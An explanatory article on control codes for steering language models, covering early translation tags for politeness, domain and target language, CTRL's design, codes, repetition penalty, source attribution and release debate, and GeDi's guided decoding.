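# Control codes in language models: steering text with prepended labels

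## What it means to condition a language model on a label, and the first uses, 2016 to 2018

A control code is a label that developers put in front of each text in a language model's training data, so that the model learns what sort of text follows it. A user can then get that sort of text by starting a prompt with the same label. The label can be an ordinary word, a special symbol that occurs nowhere else, or a web address. If every product review in the training data starts with "Positive" or "Negative", a prompt that starts with "Negative" should produce a complaint. Translation researchers were using the method by 2016, and it is still in use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent large model, describes starting each training text with a short line that gives its content type, language, domain and source.

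### Predicting text, with and without a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), appends it, and runs the model again. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt. Programs often set a parameter called temperature below 1, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be drawn.

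Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that real texts come out probable. In practice this means minimising the next-token loss, which for one text is

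$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

The loss is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 24 means the same average uncertainty as a choice among 24 equally likely tokens.

Adding a label changes very little in this. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, the paper that gave control codes their name, keep the same product but let every factor depend on a code $c$ too, so $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ turns into $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$. The product is then $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of the text given the code, and the loss becomes $-\sum_i \ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$. A model that learns this is a class-conditional language model. The code needs no special machinery, since it can simply be the first token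 of the sequence.

Prepending a label works because of attention. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind CTRL and most large language models since, each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step updates the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. A mask blocks later positions so that the model can't look up the token it has to predict. Every position can therefore draw directly on a code placed at the first position, and the five-hundredth token has as short a path to it as the second.

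Nobody has to explain the label to the model. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and if texts from Reddit read differently from texts from Wikipedia, then predictions that take the label into account are better predictions. A model without the label has to work out the source from the text itself. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use this pair of sources to spell it out. The unlabelled prediction is an average over the possible sources $f$, weighted by how probable each one looks so far:

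$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\sum_f p(x_i\mid x_{<i},f)\,p(f\mid x_{<i})$$

A language model trained on unlabeled text from many sources in effect averages its predictions over those sources, weighting each by how likely it is given the text so far. A few sentences that resemble Reddit posts increase the weight on Reddit, so the model continues in that style. If a label gives the source as an input, the model no longer has to infer it from the text.

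The wording of a label hardly matters for conditioning, as long as the label sorts the texts into groups. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents, then repeated the experiment with the addresses scrambled into meaningless strings. The resulting models did about equally well on downstream tests.

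### How much a label can be worth

There is a hard limit on how much a label can help prediction, and it is lower than one might guess. Take a model that already predicts as well as anything could without the label, and give it the label $c$ as well. By Bayes' rule, the loss on a text $x$ falls by

$$\ln p(x\mid c)-\ln p(x)=\ln p(c\mid x)-\ln p(c)$$

On the right, $p(c)$ is how common the label is, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of the label given the text. The reduction in loss is largest when the text leaves no doubt about the label. Then $p(c\mid x)=1$ and the reduction is $-\ln p(c)$. With 50 equally common codes, that is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats for the entire document.

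Averaged over all texts, the saving is the mutual information between text and code, written $I(X;C)$. It cannot exceed the entropy of the code, $H(C)$, which measures how uncertain the code is before one reads anything:

$$I(X;C)=H(C)-H(C\mid X)\le H(C)$$

Castillo and colleagues prove the matching statement from the other side. In their setting, a model that ignores its control signal pays exactly the mutual information between signal and text, given the preceding context. For 50 equally common codes the entropy is again ln 50. Spread over a document of 500 tokens, 3.9 nats come to less than 0.008 per token, a change in perplexity of under one percent. Codes of unequal frequency have a lower ceiling, and for a label that marks a rare class, such as toxic text, it is much lower. (Real models fall short of ideal prediction, so a label can save them somewhat more than this if it happens to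 repair their mistakes.)

Most of the saving also comes early. The same identity holds for the first $i$ tokens of a text, so the saving up to that point depends only on how much those tokens reveal about the class. Suppose ten tokens raise the probability of the right source from 2% to 90%. The label has then saved ln 45, or 3.8 nats, and can save at most about 0.1 more over the rest of the document, however long it is. In translation, a label that names the target language helps a lot in predicting the first word, but very little once that word is known to be Spanish.

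Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested parts of this on artificial languages. Their grammars had five two-way switches, giving 32 kinds of text, and the labels gave some or all of the switch settings. Half of the training texts carried labels. When labels were present at test time, the loss was substantially lower. Without them, the models predicted no better than a model trained without labels. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the switch settings from the models' internal states. For models trained with three or five labels, the classifiers did no better than chance after 5 tokens, but by 50 or 100 tokens they did nearly as well as those for the model trained without labels. The paper reports position-by-position losses only for the unlabelled case, so the claim about early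 tokens is supported more by the algebra than by measurement.

The same experiment also showed a drawback of training with labels. A model that usually receives the labels gets less practice at inferring the information they carry from the text. Given the first 5 tokens of a sentence and no label, the model trained without labels finished it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two models did equally well.

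Some labels help the model predict text later in the document. A length label helps most near the end. A full web address gives more information than a class label because it often contains words that the document later uses. *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributes the faster fall in training loss with prepended addresses to the model copying those words.

A control code can steer generation even though it helps prediction only slightly during training. When generation starts, there is no text yet, so the code is the only evidence about what is coming. It shapes the first few tokens, which then help keep the rest consistent with the code. If there is a prompt, it is also evidence and can conflict with the code. The training data contain few if any examples of such conflicts (a Reddit post is not labelled "Wikipedia"), so the training loss doesn't determine which one the model should follow.

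The identity also implies that a right label can lower the loss by at most $-\ln p(c)$, while a wrong label can raise it without limit, because $p(c\mid x)$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. This asymmetry shows up repeatedly in the early experiments.

### Politeness, 2016

German has a familiar "you" (*du*) and a polite one (*Sie*). English does not make this distinction, so an English sentence doesn't specify which one its translation should use. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) let the user choose. They used grammatical rules to label the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Sentences with a polite pronoun were labelled polite, and those with a familiar pronoun or an ordinary imperative were labelled informal. This gave 0.48 million polite sentences and 1.09 million informal ones, with the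 rest neutral. They then added a token for the label to the end of the English sentence.

A tag worked as well at the end of the source sentence as at the beginning. In translation systems of the time, one half of the network, the encoder, read the whole source sentence. The other half, the decoder, used attention over all the source positions to write each word of the translation, so it could use the tag wherever it appeared.

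During training, only half of the labelled sentences carried their tag at any one time, so the system still worked without a tag. Neutral sentences received a random tag equally often, which taught the model to ignore the tag in sentences that addressed nobody.

The test used 2,000 sentences whose English contained some form of "you". Without a tag, the system produced 351 polite translations. With the polite tag, it produced 1,728, along with 208 neutral and 64 informal ones. With the informal tag, it produced 1,831 informal translations and 28 polite ones. Sennrich and colleagues report compliance of 96% and 98%, counting neutral output as compliant. Counting only outputs in the requested class, a stricter measure called label fidelity, gives 86% and 92%. The same rules labelled the training data and scored the output, which probably raised the scores a little.

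The tags also affected translation quality, as measured by BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The score was 20.7 without tags, 23.9 when each sentence carried the tag that matched its human translation, and 17.9 when every sentence was tagged polite. On a random sample of subtitles, where most sentences address no one, the number of neutral translations barely changed under either tag, so the second precaution had worked.

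The text could also override the tag when the two conflicted. "Give me the telephone!" became polite with the polite tag, but "You foolish boy" stayed familiar whichever tag it had, since people who say that are rarely being polite. Sennrich and colleagues therefore call the tags soft constraints.

Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016) soon used the same method in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, adding a politeness tag to a commercial English-to-Korean system. They found 70 to 80% accuracy on a small test, and in 43 of 50 sentences the meaning stayed exactly the same across politeness settings. *One Source, Two Targets* (2021) reused the German data and tags and again found that most translations had the requested politeness. *Multi-Task Neural Models for Translating Between Styles Within and Across Languages* (2018) used language models to supply labels that no grammatical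 rule could. It ranked English sentences by how much better a model of formal English predicted them than a model of informal English did, and took the formal and informal examples for its French-to-English system from the two ends of the ranking.

### Domains and languages

A domain code names the source of a text. *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation* (Kobus, Crego and Senellart, 2016) tested such codes in English-to-French translation with six domains: computing, literature, medicine, news, parliamentary debates and tourism. "Administer" needs one French verb in a drug leaflet and another in politics, so a system given the domain should choose better. The paper compared adding a domain token to the end of the source sentence, as with politeness, with attaching the domain to the vector of every source word.

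The token raised BLEU by only about 0.1 on average over a system trained on the same 4.3 million sentence pairs without labels, with gains in four domains and losses in two. The per-word version improved all six, by between 0.26 and 0.92. A single token may therefore be a weak signal in practice, even though it can in principle influence every output word.

Kobus and colleagues then deliberately gave their per-word system the wrong domain. Scores fell by 10 to 14 BLEU points on computing texts, but by only 0.81 on news labelled as parliamentary debate, presumably because the two sound alike. The correct label had raised scores by less than one point, because most of the information it carries is already in the source sentence. A wrong label could therefore do much more harm than the correct one did good, as the limit on a label's value would suggest, although the comparison is loose because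 BLEU is not the loss.

A source sentence doesn't indicate which language it should be translated into, so Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put a token for the target language at the start of the input and trained one network on many language pairs. For twelve pairs, they compared single networks of 255 to 650 million parameters with twelve separate networks totalling 3 billion. BLEU fell by an average of 5.6% with the smallest single network and 2.5% with the largest. Google was already using the method in production.

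More surprisingly, the network could translate between language pairs that it had never seen in training. One model, trained only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish examples, scored 21.62 when given Portuguese text and the token for Spanish. A second model, which also had examples in the reverse directions, scored 24.75. So the code had a meaning at least partly independent of the inputs it had accompanied in training. Direct translation was still worse than translating in two steps through English, which scored 30.91. For Spanish to Japanese, a much more distant pair, direct translation scored 9.14 and two-step translation scored 18.00.

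### Several attributes at once

All of this work was on translation, where the source sentence determines the content of the output. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, dropped the source sentence and conditioned the model on labels alone. They collected about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, split them into 2.8 million sentences, and labelled each sentence for six attributes, which are properties that a user wants to control. Their model was a recurrent network without attention, which reads text word by word and must carry forward any information it will need later. They therefore fed it the labels as a vector at every step, instead of only once at the start.

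The labels lowered test perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3. This is a real but small gain of about 0.05 nats per token, or 0.9 over a sentence of 20 tokens, as the limit would suggest. Flipping one label to its opposite raised perplexity by more than all six labels together had lowered it, at least for the attributes easiest to spot. Perplexity rose to 27.5 with the wrong value for personal voice and to 27.2 when descriptive sentences carried the opposite label. A flipped sentiment label only raised it to 24.3.

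Ficler and Goldberg then had the model generate sentences and checked how well these matched the requested labels.

| Attribute | How Ficler and Goldberg labelled it | How well the output matched |
|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | Contains "I" or "my" | 100% when requested, 99.85% when not |
| Theme | Lists of typical words | 91.7% to 99.9%, depending on the theme |
| Length | Word count | At least 97.4% within two words of the range |
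| Descriptive | At least 35% adjectives | 85.7% when requested, 96% when not |
| Sentiment | The reviewer's score | Judges told positive from negative in 86.3% of pairs |
| Professional style | The reviewer's status on the site | Judges picked the "critic" in 72.1% of pairs |

For the last two rows, guessing would score 50%. When one sentence of the pair was meant to be neutral, the judges' success on sentiment fell to between 63% and 70%. The near-perfect scores are for attributes defined by a simple word count, and the same count was used to score the output. The selection of sentences also favored the model, because Ficler and Goldberg generated 1,000 for each combination of labels and kept those to which the model assigned the highest probability.

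They also compared the labelled model with separate models trained only on the wanted sentences. With one or two conditions and plenty of matching text, the separate model was better. As more conditions were added, its training data ran out, while the labelled model could still learn from all the data. The labelled model could also combine labels it had never seen together. They retrained it without the 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot. When given both labels, it still used personal pronouns every time, and 82.4% of its sentences were about the plot, compared with 97.8% when it was trained on the full data.

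Controlling style could make the content less accurate. *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (2018) trained models on 88,000 synthetic restaurant descriptions in the styles of different personalities. The model that received the style as a single token wrote varied and coherent text, but it made more errors about the restaurants than a model given more detailed style information.

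By 2018, a label could reliably set a pronoun, a language or the topic of a sentence, but it was unclear whether one could steer a general-purpose model writing whole passages on any subject. The largest network conditioned on labels had 650 million parameters and translated one sentence at a time, and the widest range of styles had been shown in single sentences about films. The labels that worked best were those that a few rules could define. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues first tried the method on a large model trained on text ranging from encyclopedia articles to forum posts.

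## CTRL, 2019: a large model trained on control codes

Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built CTRL (short for Conditional Transformer Language model). It had 1.63 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as the largest network in Google's translation experiments, and it wrote whole passages on any subject. They did not need anyone to label the training text by hand, because much of the text on the web already comes with labels. A page has an address, a product review has a star rating, and a Reddit post has a title and belongs to a subreddit, one of the site's many forums. They turned these labels into control codes.

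### Building the model

The team filtered and compressed 180 GB of text into 140 GB of training data. Most of it was general text, such as Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news archives, Reddit posts and the OpenWebText collection of web pages. For translation, the team added sentence pairs from sources such as the European Parliament and the United Nations. For question answering, they added questions and answers from several existing datasets, without the documents that contained the answers.

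CTRL's vocabulary has 246,534 tokens, about four times as many as similar models. Most common words are therefore a single token, so the model needs fewer steps to write a passage. The model turns each token into a vector of 1,280 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result passes through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention step with 16 heads, which are separate weightings of the earlier positions, followed by a small network that expands every vector to 8,192 numbers and shrinks it back to 1,280. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities. The layers contain about 1.32 billion parameters and the table of token vectors another 0.32 billion, so the large vocabulary takes up almost a fifth of the model.

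Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips. Each of the 800,000 training steps used 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens, for a total of about 210 billion tokens.

The codes entered the data in two ways. Keskar and colleagues treated the text as one long stream of tokens and cut it into sequences of equal length, 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another. They put the domain code at the front of every sequence. A novel of 100,000 tokens makes about 390 sequences of 256, and each starts with `Books`, even if it opens mid-sentence.

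Other codes, such as a review's rating or a page's address, stayed in their original place in the text, often at the start of a document. When a long web page spanned several sequences, only the first contained the address. The rest contained only the code `Links` and the next part of the page.

Repeating the domain code in every sequence, instead of giving it once per document, raises the limit on how much it can help prediction. With 50 equally common codes, the code can lower the total loss by at most 3.9 nats per sequence. That is only 0.015 nats per token, which lowers perplexity by about 1.5%.

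CTRL also learns to predict ratings but not domain codes, because the domain code is always given, while a rating appears in the middle of the stream like any other token. The model therefore writes ratings of its own when generating text. When asked for a one-star review, it wrote one, then wrote "Rating: 1.0" and started another.

Unlike the 2016 politeness system, CTRL always needed a code, because every sequence in its training data began with one. In the instructions published with the model, Keskar and colleagues tell users who get nonsense to check that their prompt starts with a valid code, and suggest `Links` for anyone with no preference.

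### The list of codes

The paper's appendix lists 50 domain codes. Nine of them stand for large collections or tasks, and the other 41 for single subreddits.

| Domain code | Training text | What can follow the code |
|---|---|---|
| `Wikipedia` | English Wikipedia | Nothing further |
| `multilingual` | German, Spanish and French Wikipedia | Nothing further |
| `Books` | Project Gutenberg | Nothing further |
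| `News` | CNN, the Daily Mail, the New York Times and others | Nothing further |
| `Reviews` | Amazon reviews | A rating from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| `Links` | OpenWebText | All or part of a web address |
| `Questions` | Questions with their answers | A question |
| `Translation` | Translated sentence pairs | A sentence and the names of two languages |
| `Explain` | Posts from a forum for simple explanations | None listed |
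| 41 others | One subreddit each | A marker for the post's title or its text |

The subreddit codes cover advice (`Legal`, `Finance`, `Relationships`), health (`Diet`, `Fitness`, `Running`), fiction (`Horror`, `Scary`, `Writing`), and politics and belief (`Politics`, `Atheism`, `Christianity`, `Feminism`, `Conspiracy`). Others cover jokes, films, games and many other topics.

Some of the codes have odd names. `Opinion` stands for r/changemyview, while r/unpopularopinion has the code `Notion`. `Confessions` stands for r/confession, but `Confession` stands for r/offmychest. A user therefore can't rely on a code's everyday meaning and has to look up which texts it accompanied in training. The names are probably odd because each code had to be a unique single token. In the CTRL software from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, every code is one entry in the model's normal vocabulary.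 `Science` at the start of a sequence steers the model toward text like that in the science forum, but anywhere else the same token is just the word "Science".

The published lists differ slightly. Keskar and colleagues give r/childfree as the source of both `Alone` and `Extract`, presumably by mistake, and mention 45 subreddits in the main text. Hugging Face's software includes five codes missing from the appendix (`Ask`, `Ass`, `Event`, `Narcissus` and `Support`). That may be why Salesforce's launch announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, gives the number as "over 50".

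### What the codes could do

The simplest use is to keep the prompt fixed and change the domain code. When Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the prompt "A knife" with the code `Reviews`, it wrote a satisfied customer's comment about a sharp tool. With `Horror`, it continued the same prompt with a scream and a weeping spider. CTRL can also generate text from a code alone. The output also follows the conventions of its source, and several of the sample Reddit posts end with an edit thanking everyone for their replies.

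A second code can narrow the request. `Reviews` followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and `Reviews` followed by a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

Web addresses give the finest control, because they often contain the outlet, the section, the date and a few words about the subject. Invented addresses also work. The team made up CNN addresses that ended in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. For 2007, CTRL wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair; for 2014, about Barack Obama and David Cameron; and for 2018, about Donald Trump and Theresa May. An address ending in "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story when the site was CNN and a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site. With George Clooney as the subject, CTRL wrote about his acting career when the address contained "style" and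 about the Trump administration when it contained "politics".

The task codes constrain the output most. Given `Questions` and a question about the capital of India, CTRL generated "New Delhi", then more questions and answers of its own. A translation prompt consists of `Translation`, the source language, a sentence in that language, and the name of the target language. The model then generates the translation.

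Keskar and colleagues also tried combinations that they had not found in the training data. They put `Diet` in front of a translation prompt that asked for the German version of "lost 10 kgs!" CTRL translated it, then continued with more pairs of English and German sentences in which the same person celebrated the weight loss. Under the normal `Translation` code, the second pair was unrelated to the first, because the translation data consisted of single sentences in random order. The diet forum's posts ran over many lines, and CTRL applied that pattern to translation, which the forum had never contained.

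In a second test, CTRL received the code `Politics` and a French title, and it wrote a post in French about American immigration policy. This is weaker evidence of new behaviour, since any model trained on enough French will tend to continue a French prompt in French. Even the diet example depends heavily on the prompt, because the translation task was set by ordinary text after the domain code. The code supplied the topic and layout.

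### Choosing words without repeating them

Generating text with CTRL also requires a method for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Random sampling gives varied text but is a poor way to answer questions. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model gave Canberra the highest probability, but it also gave some to Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and other cities, so a random draw will sometimes pick a wrong answer. Two common remedies are to sample only from the $k$ most likely tokens, or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Both exclude very unlikely words but can still allow wrong answers such as Sydney.

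Greedy decoding solves the Canberra problem by always taking the most likely token, but its output tends to get stuck repeating the same phrase or sentence, even with large models. Once a phrase has occurred twice, the model assigns a high probability to a third occurrence, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break the pattern.

Keskar and colleagues therefore kept decoding close to greedy but lowered the scores of tokens that the model had already generated. If $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ the temperature and $g$ the list of tokens generated so far, the probability of choosing token $i$ next is

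$$p_i=\frac{\exp\left(x_i/(T\cdot I(i\in g))\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(x_j/(T\cdot I(j\in g))\right)}$$

where $I$ equals $\theta$ for tokens in the list and 1 for all others. With $\theta=1$, this is ordinary sampling. The team found that $\theta\approx1.2$ gave a good balance between accurate answers and varied text. The penalty applies only during generation and plays no part in training.

With greedy decoding and $\theta=1.2$, the model picks a used token only if its score is more than 20% above that of the best unused one. If the best unused token scores 11, a used token scoring 12 drops to 10 and is not picked, while one scoring 14 drops to 11.7 and is. Words that the grammar or format clearly requires can therefore still recur, which is presumably how CTRL kept writing "Q:" and "A:" before its questions and answers. As Keskar and colleagues point out, the method needs a model with reliable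 probabilities, because otherwise the penalty will also exclude words that belong in the text.

The formula works as intended only for positive scores, a limitation the paper does not discuss. Dividing a score of −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which makes the repeated token more likely. The penalty's strength also depends on the general level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score does not affect ordinary sampling, but it changes the effect of the penalty. So a value of 1.2 suited CTRL but would not necessarily suit another model.

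### Working out where a text came from

The domain codes divide the training data into separate parts, so the model can also work in the opposite direction. Given a text, it can estimate which source the text most resembles. By Bayes' rule, the probability of code $c$ given text $x$ is

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

CTRL already computes the first factor, the probability of the text given a code. A program puts each code in turn in front of the text, records the probability the model assigns to the text, and ranks the codes.

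The sample results that Keskar and colleagues published with their source code give the perplexity of a text under each domain code. "I lost 10 lbs! Feeling great!" had a perplexity of 29.0 under `Diet`, 29.2 under `Weight` and 36.2 under `Fitness`. The ratio between two perplexities compounds with every token. If the sentence has eight tokens, it is about six times as probable under `Diet` as under `Fitness` (36.2 divided by 29.0, to the eighth power), but only about 7% more probable than under `Weight`. In a longer text, the same differences in perplexity would favor one source much more strongly.

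The second factor, $p(c)$, is the prior, meaning how likely each source is before anyone looks at the text. Keskar and colleagues tried using each source's share of the training data, but found that this favoured the large sources too heavily. For example, a source with a hundred times as much text as the diet forum starts with an advantage of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over eight tokens, that is enough for it to beat `Diet` even if its perplexity on the sentence is 51 and `Diet`'s is 29. The team instead used a uniform prior, which treats all the sources as equally likely. The ranking therefore shows which source the text is most typical of, and no longer estimates where such a text in the training data probably came from.

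Salesforce published rankings of the likely sources for nine short texts. Most were unsurprising. The legal advice forum ranked first for a complaint about a landlord's lawsuit, and Project Gutenberg ranked first for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet. But small changes to a text could alter its ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, they were a forum for simple explanations, r/science and r/unpopularopinion. Salesforce explained that the full stop makes the sentence a complete statement, while the version without it could be the start of a longer one. It might continue "that some people believe", which is likely to appear in a forum that explains things.

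The forum for simple explanations was also the top-ranked source for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", again without a full stop. Opposite claims often appear in the same places because people argue about them there. For "I love God", the second most likely source after `Christianity` was `Atheism`. Keskar and colleagues therefore warn against using the rankings to judge whether a statement is true.

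CTRL's attribution method only compares how well a text fits each control code. Salesforce's announcement overstated the method by presenting it as a way to find which part of the training data had most influenced a generated text. Measuring that influence would require removing some of the data, retraining the model and seeing how the output changed. The paper also doesn't test how often the method identifies the right source for texts of known origin, although the team could have set some training text aside for this.

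The same calculation works with any model trained on source labels, but it needs one run for every label. That takes little compute for 50 sources but is impractical for millions of separate documents. In later work on source-aware training, developers instead attach an identifier to each document and train the model to produce that identifier, much like a citation.

### What the samples leave open

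Keskar and colleagues claimed that control codes let users steer text more explicitly and that the output varies predictably with the code. Their evidence is 23 sample passages, and they don't explain how they chose them. The earlier work on translation and film reviews had included counts of how often the output matched the label. The CTRL paper has no such count for any code, no accuracy score for translation or question answering, and no comparison with a model of the same size trained on the same text without codes. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much the codes added beyond what a well-chosen prompt could have done. Other researchers later made some of these measurements.

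The samples are good evidence that the codes can change a text's genre, topic and period, since any reader can see the differences. But the content can be wrong. By September 2007, the date in the invented CNN address, Gordon Brown had replaced Tony Blair as prime minister. The 2018 article has Trump and May meeting for the first time, but they first met in January 2017. A sample under the `Wikipedia` code credits Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which Karl Marx wrote as an attack on him. Near-greedy decoding didn't prevent such mistakes. CTRL correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but gave its population as 650,000, when it was about 430,000. The text can also contradict itself, as in a `Relationships` post whose title calls a neighbour a jerk but which starts by describing the neighbours as really nice people.

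Every code named a source, a task or some detail that the source already recorded. None stood for toxicity or any other property that a developer might want to keep out of the output. Websites don't mark their pages as abusive or polite, so this easy way of getting labels could not provide a code for toxicity. A user could only choose a source with more polite text and hope that the model had learned to imitate that politeness. To control toxicity directly, developers would first have to label a large amount of text for it.

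### Publishing the model

Salesforce released CTRL when AI developers disagreed about whether to publish large language models. In February 2019, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version, citing concern about malicious uses in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released larger versions in stages, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes as a way to gain time to study the risks and benefits of each size. By August, OpenAI had published a 774-million-parameter version but was still withholding the largest.

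CTRL was slightly bigger than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was withholding, and Salesforce published all of its weights (the trained parameters) in September. In *Pretrained AI Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), three members of the CTRL team, explained why they had little faith in researchers restraining themselves. They argued that AI research is organised around leaderboards, and that people competing for the top spot are badly placed to judge the risks of their own work. Holding back one model doesn't stop that competition and may even encourage it, because proof that something is possible gives others a strong incentive to build it. OpenAI's experience gave this argument some support, as by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

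The argument supports the claim that withholding a model achieves little better than it supports the claim that publishing one is safe. To address this, Salesforce had its plans reviewed before release by experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works on norms for AI research, and by external members of its own ethics council. The team also worked through scenarios of misuse. Salesforce still made the final decision, so the review was more a check on self-regulation than a replacement for it.

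CTRL came with a code of conduct that asked people not to use the model to promote violence, hatred or human rights abuses, among other things. Keskar and colleagues acknowledged that the code had no legal force. They also asked users to email them about how they were using the model, and to consider a list of questions, including how a science fiction author would turn their research into a dystopian story. According to the published instructions, the training data would stay private, so outsiders could run the attribution method but could not check its results against the original texts.

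Salesforce later built a detector for machine-generated text, partly to limit the harm CTRL might do. *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* reports that a detector trained on GPT-2's output worked fairly well on CTRL's, but one trained on CTRL's output did poorly on GPT-2's. When Salesforce fine-tuned the text generators on news articles or political speeches, as someone trying to avoid detection might, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI had estimated in August 2019 that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

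## Contrasting two codes to guide another model, 2020 and 2021

A year after CTRL appeared, another Salesforce team, including several people who had worked on CTRL, tried to fix two of its weaknesses. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) pointed out that control codes do little to stop a model from writing something unwanted. A code also carries over other features of the text it was trained on, so someone who wants a cheerful story and asks CTRL for a five-star rating may get an Amazon review.

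GeDi (short for "generative discriminator" and pronounced "Jedi") still uses control codes, but in a small class-conditional model that guides a larger model without codes. The larger model writes the text, and the guide only adjusts the probabilities of the next token. At each step, GeDi compares the guide's predictions under the code for the wanted class with its predictions under the anti-code, the code for the unwanted class. Tokens that are more likely under the wanted code become more likely in the output. In the experiments, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters guided one with 1.5 billion.

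### One step of GeDi

Take a guide model that Krause and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews, with one code for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The program runs the guide twice on the text so far, once with each code in front. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns these into class probabilities, much as Keskar and colleagues had used it to rank the likely sources of a finished text. For a text $x_{1:t}$ that ends in a candidate token $x_t$, the probability that it belongs to the wanted class $c$ and not to the unwanted class $\bar c$ is

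$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c)}{\sum_{c'\in\{c,\bar c\}}P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c')}$$

The prior $P(c)$ is one half if both classes are equally common. The program already has the factors for the earlier tokens from previous steps, so only the last factor is new. It then multiplies the class probability into the large model's distribution:

$$P_w(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\propto P_{LM}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P(c\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

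The exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of the steering. The example below uses invented numbers to show the step for the first word of a text, with $\omega = 1$.

| Next word | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Class probability | Large model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cinematic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| great | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| dull | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

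The guide learned from film reviews, so it gives "cinematic" a high probability under either code. Direct conditional generation, or sampling straight from the guide, would produce the word 40% of the time, even in a text about cooking. But the word is no evidence of sentiment, so its class probability is exactly one half. If "great", "dull" and "cinematic" were the only words, guidance would raise the share of "great" from 48% to 87%, lower that of "dull" from 48% to 9%, and leave "cinematic" at just under 5%.

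This cancellation lets a guide trained on one kind of text steer the writing of another kind, but it removes only what the two classes share. If the positive reviews in the training data were mostly about comedies and the negative ones were not, the contrast would favour comedy too.

GeDi needs two runs of the guide per step, however large the vocabulary is. An ordinary classifier could also estimate class probabilities, but it would have to read the text once for every candidate token, or tens of thousands of times per step. The guide and the large model must divide text into the same tokens, but the method otherwise needs only the large model's next-token probabilities. Krause and colleagues' published code could also guide GPT-3 through OpenAI's online interface.

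### Strength, length and filtering

Krause and colleagues used an exponent of 30. Applied to the table, that exponent would make the guide weight "great" about 60 million times as heavily as a neutral word and $10^{30}$ times as heavily as "dull". Neutral words would disappear along with negative ones, and the large model's own probabilities would hardly matter.

In practice the effect is milder, because GeDi also adjusts for length. Suppose each token of a 50-token text is on average 1.5 times as likely under the positive code. The combined odds are then more than 600 million to one, and no single next token can change them noticeably. So the program in effect uses the average evidence per token instead of the total:

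$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{s/t}}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c')^{s/t}}$$

Here $t$ is the current length and $s$ is a scale that the guide learns in training. With $s=1$, the odds in this example are 1.5 to 1, and the class probability is 0.6. Krause and colleagues found that the adjustment made generation more robust across texts of different lengths.

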